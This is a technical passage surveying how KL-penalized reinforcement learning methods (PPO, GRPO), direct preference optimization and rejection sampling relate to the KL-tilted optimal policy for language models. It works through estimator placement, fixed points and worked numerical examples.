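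The table treats a whole response as one action and assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Putting k3 in the reward is the worst choice because the resulting objective has no maximum. It subtracts the forward divergence from the penalty, and that divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference policy can produce approaches zero. The objective therefore rewards the policy for dropping such responses.

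Correct gradients are easy to obtain. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies k3 by π(y)/π(y) with the denominator held constant. This factor always equals 1, but its derivative supplies the missing term. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased gradient estimator, which reduces noise by using whole next-token distributions instead of single sampled tokens.

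### The optimum under a forward penalty

With a forward penalty over whole responses, the derivative of the objective with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄) − β · (π(y) − π_ref(y)),

where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. Setting it to zero gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ = β + r̄.

In the example with three responses and β = 1, Λ is about 2.195 and the policy is (0.319, 0.167, 0.514), compared with (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) for π*. Its expected reward is higher than that of π*, 1.195 instead of 1.020, but its value under the original objective is 0.050 lower.

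With a weak penalty, the difference reverses. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves the best response with probability 0.945, while π* gives it 0.9999. Under π*, a worse response's probability falls exponentially in its reward gap divided by β, but under a forward penalty it falls only in proportion to β. A model trained with a small β and k3 in the loss could therefore end up more diverse than π*.

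Tang and Munos tested this on problems with 100 possible responses, where they could compute KL(π ‖ π*). Correct gradient estimates reduced this distance to a minimum that was lower when each step used more samples. With k3 in the loss, more samples brought the policy closer to the forward-penalized optimum, but its distance from π* leveled off.

For language models, the size of the effect depends on how far the policy moves, because the two divergences nearly agree when the policies are similar. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problem set with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from the reference, k3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse divergence, while the correct gradients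 reduced it steadily.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the placements of k1 and k3 in larger runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled five responses per prompt and computed each response's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the other four, without dividing by a standard deviation. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, as expected, because that objective has no maximum. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at some values of β and for Llama at every value except 0.1, although the term's gradient averages to zero. They suggest that noise in this gradient causes the instability.

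Training was stable with the other two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen was more accurate with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6.2% on average on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. In a shorter Qwen run at β = 0.1, k3 in both the reward and the loss also did better than k3 in the loss alone.

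These results favor the correct gradient, but they don't measure how close any model came to π*, since a policy can also gain accuracy by moving past π*. Shah and colleagues provide more direct evidence from checkpoints of the Qwen runs, which had a smaller forward divergence with k3 in the loss and lower entropy with k1 in the reward. The policies from the two placements therefore differed in the direction expected from the gradients.

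### Dividing by the standard deviation

Doubling every reward in J has the same effect as halving β, but it leaves GRPO's standardized rewards unchanged, so β must mean something different in GRPO than in J.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policies at which GRPO comes to rest, leaving clipping aside and treating each response as a single action. Their penalty is k3 in the loss, so it is a forward penalty (which they, too, call "reverse"). For large groups the stationary policies satisfy

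π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − (r(y) − r̄)/(βσ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π itself. This is the forward-penalized optimum with βσ in place of β. As the policy becomes more consistent, σ shrinks and the penalty loses influence.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, prove a similar result in exponential form. If each update of unclipped GRPO maximizes its objective exactly and the groups are large, the next policy is

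π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − r̄)/(βσ)),

with r̄ and σ taken from the previous policy. They describe this as in line with Vojnovic and Yun's result, but their theorem assumes a reverse penalty. It matches only a variant that Vojnovic and Yun discuss separately, and not GRPO with k3 in the loss.

The exponential form is easy to work out for rewards of 0 and 1. If the policy succeeds with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the standardized rewards of a correct and an incorrect response differ by 1/σ. The update therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(1/(βσ)). A fixed point has to satisfy

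log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/(β · √(p(1 − p))),

where p₀ is the reference policy's success rate.

For p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, this equation has two solutions, at about 0.68 and 0.935. Starting from the reference policy, successive updates give success rates of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70 and settle at 0.68. The plain tilt would give 0.40. The upper solution is unstable. A policy that starts slightly above it moves to p = 1, because σ keeps shrinking and this weakens the penalty further.

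*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the same behavior through the objective. For 0/1 rewards, standardizing the advantages replaces the gradient of p with the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). With a reverse KL penalty, GRPO therefore follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the example, this function has a local maximum of 1.40 at p = 0.68 and a higher value of 1.53 at p = 1. Training from p₀ = 0.2 therefore reaches a policy that is not optimal even for the objective that GRPO implicitly follows.

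Below a β of about 0.90 both interior solutions disappear, and training drives the success rate to 1. For an easier prompt with p₀ = 0.8, there is no interior solution even at β = 1, although the plain tilt would stop at 0.92. With a forward penalty there is always exactly one interior solution. Here are the success rates for p₀ = 0.2, including β = 0.04, which was the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote:

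| Reward and penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, reverse (π*) | 0.405 | 1 − 6 × 10^(−11) |
| Plain, forward | 0.447 | 0.968 |
| Standardized, reverse | 0.681 | 1 |
| Standardized, forward (GRPO, large groups) | 0.670 | 0.999 |

The solutions in all four rows preserve the reference policy's relative odds among correct responses. For 0/1 rewards, each interior solution is therefore an exact tilt of the reference policy, but with a different coefficient. GRPO's policy at β = 0.04 is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of about 0.12. This error is mild for a single prompt, but the coefficient changes with p₀, so no single β describes the trained model on all prompts.

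In groups of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the reward difference, and for p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1 the forward-penalized solution drops from 0.670 to 0.447. The original GRPO objective also divides each response's contribution by its length. This reinforces short correct responses more per token than long ones, so equally correct responses no longer keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

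Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation removes most of the problem. If the penalty is also a correct reverse KL penalty, the fixed point is the tilted distribution with coefficient β · G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. The factor G/(G − 1) appears because each response is included in its own group's mean. For groups of eight, setting β = 0.1 gives an effective coefficient of about 0.114.

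Putting k1 in the reward before standardizing also preserves π*. For large groups, the average update is then the gradient of J divided by the standard deviation of the penalized reward, so it vanishes at the same policy. But when Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with the penalty in the reward, all three runs collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the penalty distorting GRPO's implicit utility. Another likely cause is that standardization discards the scale of the penalized rewards. When all responses in a group are correct, their penalized rewards differ only through the penalty, and standardization enlarges those differences to unit size no matter how small β is. The updates also don't shrink near π*, because the standard deviation goes to zero there.

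### Penalizing each token separately

The formulas so far treat a response as one action. In practice, GRPO adds up a penalty for each token. Differentiating those penalties one by one ignores how each token changes which prefixes the policy visits later, and therefore the later penalties. Tang and Munos, Yao and colleagues, and Zhang and Ba all derive the missing part. In the full gradient of the reverse divergence, each token's weight contains its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, while the token-by-token version contains only its own.

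PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, so each token's return automatically includes the penalties on later tokens. Without those later penalties, π* is no longer the fixed point, even with a reverse KL penalty. Each token's probability then depends only on the expected reward after it, instead of on the soft value, which also accounts for later penalties.

The two-token version of the example shows the size of the error. The first token is A or B, and B leads to the second or third response. The fixed points follow from solving the second token first and then the first, with plain rewards and no standardization:

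| Penalty | Probabilities at β = 1 | Shortfall at β = 1 | Shortfall at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, whole response (π*) | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse, token by token | (0.325, 0.286, 0.389) | 0.0017 | below 0.00001 |
| Forward, whole response | (0.319, 0.167, 0.514) | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| Forward, token by token | (0.344, 0.277, 0.379) | 0.0002 | 0.084 |

The last row corresponds to k3 in the loss as GRPO applies it. At β = 1 it comes very close to π* because its two errors cancel. Ignoring later penalties makes B too attractive, and the forward penalty makes it less so. At β = 0.1 the errors no longer cancel, and this row has the largest shortfall. Nothing suggests that they would cancel over the thousands of tokens in a long response.

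Experiments have given mixed results on whether the missing terms help. Yao and colleagues restored them by adding the later log-ratios after standardization. With this change, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with the token-by-token penalty and 53.1% with no penalty. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, the token-by-token penalty did better, at 46.5% against 41.1%.

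Zhang and Ba recommend the token-by-token form for long reasoning, though they acknowledge that the whole-response form is the correct gradient of the stated objective. In their search-engine tasks, WARP, which uses a whole-response penalty, answered 10.6% of questions correctly, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But these methods differ in more than the penalty, and Shah and colleagues found the whole-response form better on mathematics. All of these comparisons are about accuracy, and the three derivations agree on which penalty has π* as its fixed point.

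### Clipping and reused batches

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the policy still equals π_old and every ratio ρ is 1, so clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect when later steps reuse the batch. If a token has a positive advantage, its advantage term stops contributing to the gradient once its ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, this happens once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

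Clipping does not move a fixed point of the exact updates, because the probability ratios there stay at 1, so Vojnovic and Yun can ignore it. It does affect how quickly training approaches that point, and it slows rare tokens most. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6 before clipping stops its gradient, but a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012. That limit could prolong recovery from a collapse in coverage. DAPO, an open training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, raises the upper clipping limit for a similar reason, and Zhang and Ba adopt the same change.

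Reusing a batch also alters the penalty. When the penalty is part of the advantage, the ratio ρ reweights it along with the reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss without this ratio, so after the first step on a batch, the penalty is averaged over responses from the old policy rather than the current one. The identity between k3 in the loss and the forward divergence then holds only approximately. The discrepancy disappears at an exact fixed point, where the old and new policies coincide, but a training run with large steps may never get close enough to a fixed point for this to happen.

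Large systems often save time by generating responses with a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic game, using β = 0.005 and delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 updates. With these delays, the gradient is not exact whether the KL estimate is placed in the reward or in the loss. But in runs that were unstable without a penalty, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept training stable. The KL term is therefore useful as a stabilizer in such runs, whether or not the policy approaches the optimum that the term defines.

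### Recipes without a fixed target

Some developers drop the penalty. Shah and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues, in the DAPO work, argue against any KL term so that the model can explore more and to save the memory a reference model takes up. They also report that the Prime-RL library's loss appears to no longer include the KL term it once had. In Shah and colleagues' own runs with up-to-date samples, a higher β generally meant lower accuracy, and a Qwen3-4B model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs did best with no penalty.

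When β = 0, there is no tilted distribution to target. With 0/1 rewards, every policy that always answers correctly is then optimal, however it divides probability among the correct responses. The limit of π* as β goes to zero is one such policy, and it keeps the reference model's odds between correct responses, but no term in the β = 0 objective favors it over the others.

Zhang and Ba point out that large-scale training runs still commonly include a KL term, and they found that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights. However, their method replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent weights. If the policy stops changing, the average catches up with it and the penalty's gradient vanishes. The policy can therefore stop changing only where the gradient of the reward is also zero, so a positive β in this kind of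 recipe does not define a finite-β target either.

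## When direct preference optimization recovers the optimum and when it does not

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to a fixed set of human comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. Unlike PPO and GRPO, it doesn't sample from the policy throughout training or need a reward for every sample. Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimizes this loss is exactly π*.

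### From the optimum to a loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler who compares responses a and b prefers a with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a random utility model, in which the labeler perceives each response's reward plus independent Gumbel noise and picks the response with the larger sum. In the running example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, labelers prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time and the third to the first 88% of the time.

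At the optimum, r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The term with Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(β · log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β · log(π*(b)/π_ref(b))).

A language model can compute everything of this form without knowing Z. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and maximizes the likelihood of the labels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

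−log σ(β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

The DPO loss is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the policy's implicit reward replaces the output of a separate model. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a DPO policy falls short of the optimum only because of errors in that reward.

For each pair, the average loss over many labels is smallest when the policy's preference probability equals the labelers'. The two log-ratios then differ by the reward difference divided by β. If this holds for enough pairs to link every response to every other, all log-ratios equal r/β minus a constant. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the constant is log Z and the policy is π*.

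This argument has five premises: labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the compared pairs link all responses, the policy class contains π*, the number of labels is unlimited, and training fully minimizes the loss. Labelers don't have to compare every pair. In the example, comparing the first response with the second and the second with the third is enough.

### Decisive labelers and scarce labels

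The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the reward as well as the order of the responses. If labelers are more decisive than the rewards imply and prefer a to b with probability σ(2(r(a) − r(b))), DPO converges to the tilted distribution for β/2. In the example with β = 1, this overshoots the optimum as far as two rounds of reference resets do, and the shortfall is almost as large as the reference policy's. A separately trained reward model would have the same error. Some preferences fit no reward function. If 60% of labelers prefer B to A, 60% prefer C to B and 60% prefer A to C, no three rewards reproduce these percentages, and DPO's result depends on how often labelers compared each pair.

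Scarce labels cause a different problem. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the majority's choice. If w beats l every time the pair appears, the loss keeps falling as the probability of l approaches zero. The loss then has no finite minimizer, and β no longer holds the policy near the reference. Unanimous results are common when there are few labels. If labelers compare the first two responses of the example three times, the second wins all three with probability 0.39.

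Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) also note in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss on a single pair approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability. Training on such data continues until the developer stops it.

### Responses that nobody compared

Now give the labelers unlimited time, but let them compare only the first two responses of the example. At β = 1 these policies have the following losses and shortfalls:

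| Policy | Probabilities | DPO loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.284 |
| Optimum | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 0.582 | 0 |
| Far from the optimum | (0.035, 0.027, 0.937) | 0.582 | 0.720 |
| Gradient descent from the reference | (0.497, 0.386, 0.117) | 0.582 | 0.166 |

The last three policies have the same ratio between the first two probabilities and therefore the same minimal loss, although one of them has more than twice the reference policy's shortfall. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If you rescale any minimizer's probabilities on the compared responses by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, you get another minimizer. The new minimizer can even give probability to responses that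 have zero probability under the reference policy.

The starting point determines which minimizer training finds. With a separate logit for each response, gradient descent lowers the first logit, raises the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. It ends at the policy in the last row, which is better than the reference. This outcome does not depend on any evidence about the third response. A language model offers less protection against a bad minimizer, because its responses share weights and training on a comparison between two of them also changes the logits of others.

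### A policy class without the optimum

Comparing every pair still does not guarantee a good policy if the policy class leaves out π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three new responses, which we can call middling, best and worst, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 (after subtracting a constant). The reference policy is uniform. The policy being trained has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so any change that makes the best response more likely lowers the probability of the middling one.

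Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, and no θ makes them match the true rewards. DPO settles on the θ whose preference probabilities are closest to the labelers', and it weights each pair by how often they compared it. If nearly all comparisons are between the middling and the worst response, the fit requires βθ = 1. This makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the middling and the best response, the fit requires 2βθ = −1, which has the right sign. At β = 1, with unlimited labels and exact minimization, the results are:

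| Comparisons | θ | Middling, best, worst | Expected reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 | 0.309 |
| Nearly all middling–worst | 1 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 0.845 | 0.730 |
| Nearly all middling–best | −0.5 | (0.186, 0.506, 0.307) | 1.199 | 0.188 |
| Nearly all best–worst | −2 | (0.016, 0.867, 0.117) | 1.750 | 0.217 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.167 | 0.200 |
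| Best policy in the class | −0.995 | (0.091, 0.664, 0.245) | 1.418 | 0.155 |

Even with perfect labels, DPO can do worse than no training, because the sign of θ flips once labelers compare the middling and worst responses about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Maximizing J over the same class with the true reward cannot do worse than the reference policy, since the class includes that policy at θ = 0.

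Gopalan and colleagues also use this example to show that DPO can fail even when a coverage condition from Song and colleagues (2024) holds. The condition requires that no policy in the class give any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. In the example, the reference is uniform over three responses, so the condition holds with a multiple of 3.

Their correction, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ(y) to each implicit reward in the loss. Unrestricted, these numbers could explain all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires

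Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

which means that adding δ to the reward would not change the gradient of J at the reference policy. In the example, this forces the middling and best responses to share one δ. Matching the true rewards then requires βθ + δ = 1 and −βθ + δ = 2, so βθ = −0.5 however often labelers compared each pair.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the best policy in the class as β grows. At β = 1 it gives θ = −0.5, while the best value is −0.995. The correction removes the dependence on pair counts, but it is still an approximation for policies near the reference.

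They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference is large, but benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence about the distance to π*.

### DPO against a separate reward model

The alternative to DPO is two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then maximizes J for that reward. Its weak point is different, since the reward model may be unable to express the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by J with the true reward:

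| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*, RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

For language models, the policy class is probably more often the problem. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy equal to π* also has to encode the soft value of every prefix, which combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities for all continuations. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

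The same mixing makes DPO need more labels. The paper analyzes a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted with a method that looks for sparse solutions has a squared error of order k · log(d)/n after n comparisons. The soft value generally depends on all d features, so DPO's error is of order d/n. With k = 10 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error. The reward model reaches the k · log(d)/n rate only with an estimator that takes a lot of computation. A practical estimator has an error of order √(k · log(d)/n), which shrinks more slowly as n grows.

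Their experiments use GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters and another trained model as the true reward. When they froze the lower half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than a version of DPO that used fresh samples. When they trained the whole policy but gave RLHF a weak reward model, DPO did better. Both results match the table, though the models are small by current standards.

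### When the preferred response loses probability

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response often fall together. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) documents the same drop on test data.

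A drop in a preferred response's probability can be correct, depending on which responses gain. At the optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z. In the running example at β = 0.5, the second response beats the first in most comparisons, but its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.193 at the optimum because the third response has a higher reward.

Razin and colleagues examined this in a simple setting, where the prompt contains a statement, the model answers with a single token such as "Yes" or "No", and DPO trains on one prompt with one preference pair. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless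 variants such as a lower-case "yes".

This happens because the network computes every token's logit from the same hidden vector, which it derives from the prompt. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden vector and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose token vectors were single numbers measuring negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. Preferring "No" to "Never" would then move the hidden vector by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This would change the logit of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" would become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" would become more likely relative to both.

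For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. They sum the vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by this score. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the effect.

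Displacement can make a model worse at what it is being trained to do. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labeled refusals as preferable to other answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Whenever a reward ranks every refusal above every other answer, π* refuses at least as often as the reference policy, so training moved these models' refusal rates away from the optimum. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop.

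Several later papers look for the cause in the loss or its gradient. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one gradient step. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. The probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

π(w) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l),

so it falls when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's is larger. They argue that the lost probability tends to flow to whichever response was already most likely. In a test with the question "11 × 12 = ?", training raised the correct answers in the data, but it also raised the model's original favorite, which was not among the preferred answers.

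Cho and colleagues examine the proposed repairs to DPO. One adds α times the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred response. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, this term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, which can pull the policy far from the reference. Another repair, DPOP, penalizes the policy when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value, but driving the rejected response's probability to zero still minimizes the loss.

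Their own method replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture, λ · π(l) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(l). If the loss falls at every step of training on a single pair, the preferred response's probability stays at or above 1 − λ times its reference probability. However, the minimizer for that pair gives the preferred response a probability of 1, which the tilted distribution does not do for any finite reward. All three repairs change the loss, so in general π* no longer minimizes it, even when every premise of DPO holds. Filtering the pairs does not change the target if enough pairs remain to link the responses.

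### Does the implicit reward behave like the reward?

Nobody can compute π* for a large model, but researchers can test whether a trained policy ranks responses as the optimum would. Chen and colleagues use the fact that, if a fraction a of raters prefers w to l,

π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) · (a/(1 − a))^(1/β).

One study compared how often models give the preferred response the higher probability with how often the exact optimum would. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four openly available models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO, ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The optimum would rank 93% to 99% correctly at the median of the β values tested. Correcting for response length narrows the gap, with the models at 53% to 54% and the optimum at 73% to 98%.

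Part of this gap may come from differences between the AlpacaFarm raters' preferences and those each developer trained on. Those differences don't arise when a model is tested on its own training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and found that, at the lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

They trace the failure to the reference model. If it favors the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 at the start of training to below 0.313 for a pair with c = 10, and to below 0.007 for one with c = 50. Small errors in the reference model are therefore easy to fix, but large ones are nearly impossible to fix. Even the optimum π* keeps some of these errors. In the running example at β =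 1, it still gives the first response more probability than the second, although 73% of labelers prefer the second.

A fairer test of the theory ranks responses by the implicit reward, which removes the reference model's contribution. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with separately trained reward models across three base models and several preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the separate models were more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the separate models were more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

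One explanation for this difference was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because its model has to generate good responses as well as recognize them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) refute this explanation. They trained Pythia-1B to tell which of two routes through a graph visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though its policy could not generate a single correct route.

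Even a policy at the exact optimum π* can rank responses perfectly and still almost never generate a correct one. By the formula for π*, a reward that separates correct from incorrect responses by δ multiplies the probability of a correct response by at most e^(δ/β). With δ/β = 10, that factor is about 22,000, which raises a probability of 10^(−12) to at most about 2 × 10^(−8).

Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker generalization to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. They trained six models on UltraFeedback and tested them on the same kind of responses, paraphrased or translated. The implicit reward lost more accuracy than the separate reward model on these responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Their analysis explains the loss by showing that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.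 If a response and its paraphrase deserve the same reward but a policy's implicit reward differs between them, the policy has missed the optimum on at least one of them.

### What fresh comparisons repair

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy π during training and has people or a reward model label them. Fitting the implicit reward by least squares on these pairs is gradient ascent on the original objective, J. The derivation uses the regularized reward from the convergence theorems, Q(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For a pair (a, b), Q(a) − Q(b) is the error in the difference of implicit rewards. If a and b are independent draws from π, half the average squared error is the variance of Q. With the samples held fixed, the gradient of this variance is −2β times the gradient of J.

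The DPO loss resembles this squared error when the errors are small, but it gives less weight to pairs with a strong predicted preference. Shi and colleagues analyze PILAF, a sampler that compensates by drawing such pairs more often, partly from interpolations between the reference and the current policy. With PILAF, online DPO approximately follows the gradient of J. The approximation worsens when rewards are large or the fit is poor, and in their experiments online DPO fell further behind RLHF as they scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 4.

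Sampling new pairs from the current policy fixes much of the coverage problem. If training has reached the policy (0.035, 0.027, 0.937) by comparing only the first two responses, about 12% of new pairs will compare the third response with one of the others, and training on their labels will soon correct its probability. This works because the policy often produces the response whose probability is wrong. New pairs won't help with a good response that the policy almost never produces, because they will almost never include it.

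Online DPO's results vary when the policy class is restricted. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, ordinary online DPO at β = 1 settles at θ ≈ −0.87. The shortfall there is 0.157 and the smallest possible is 0.155, so the fresh pairs remove nearly all of the avoidable loss. But Shi and colleagues construct another problem in which online DPO, even with PILAF, ends exactly where ordinary DPO does and strictly below RLHF.

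Sampling preference pairs from the model being trained does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled their refusal pairs from the model they trained, which is why so many pairs consisted of two similar refusals. Those pairs reflected the model's outputs only at the start of training. Sampling new pairs as training proceeds should help, because harmful answers would begin to appear and be ranked below refusals.

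The quality of the labels matters too. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B with newly sampled responses. Labels from a separate reward model raised Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9%, while labels from the policy's own implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%.

Some online methods also change the target. Kim and colleagues' algorithm resets the reference to the latest policy in every round, which moves the target as in approximate policy mirror descent. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, keep the reference fixed and rank newly sampled programs by which automatic tests they pass. In a small programming task, their policy reached a 90% success rate after about 100,000 sampled programs, while GRPO with a reward only for passing every test had not reached it after 512,000. But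 each test always gives the same result for a given program, so a program that passes more tests wins every comparison, and no finite reward difference fits such labels. The loss therefore keeps decreasing as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, and a high success rate is not evidence that the policy is close to a tilted distribution.

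## What rejection sampling and best-of-n selection converge to

PPO, GRPO and DPO approach π* by adjusting a model's weights. Other methods leave the weights alone, draw several responses from the reference policy and keep the good ones. Exact rejection sampling selects responses so that they follow π*. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, despite its name, trains a model on the responses that pass some test, which generally leads to a different distribution. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses, and its output distribution is often close to a tilted distribution but rarely equal to one.

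### Drawing from the optimum exactly

Exact rejection sampling draws a response y from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any response can earn. If it rejects the response, it draws again. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) credits the method to von Neumann. The probability of drawing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every response, so the accepted responses follow π*, and the method doesn't require computing Z.

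In the running example at β = 1, the sampler accepts the first response with probability 0.135, the second with probability 0.368 and the third always. Overall it accepts about 27% of draws, so one sample from π* takes 3.7 draws on average. In general the expected number of draws is

exp(r_max/β)/Z = exp((r_max − β · log Z)/β).

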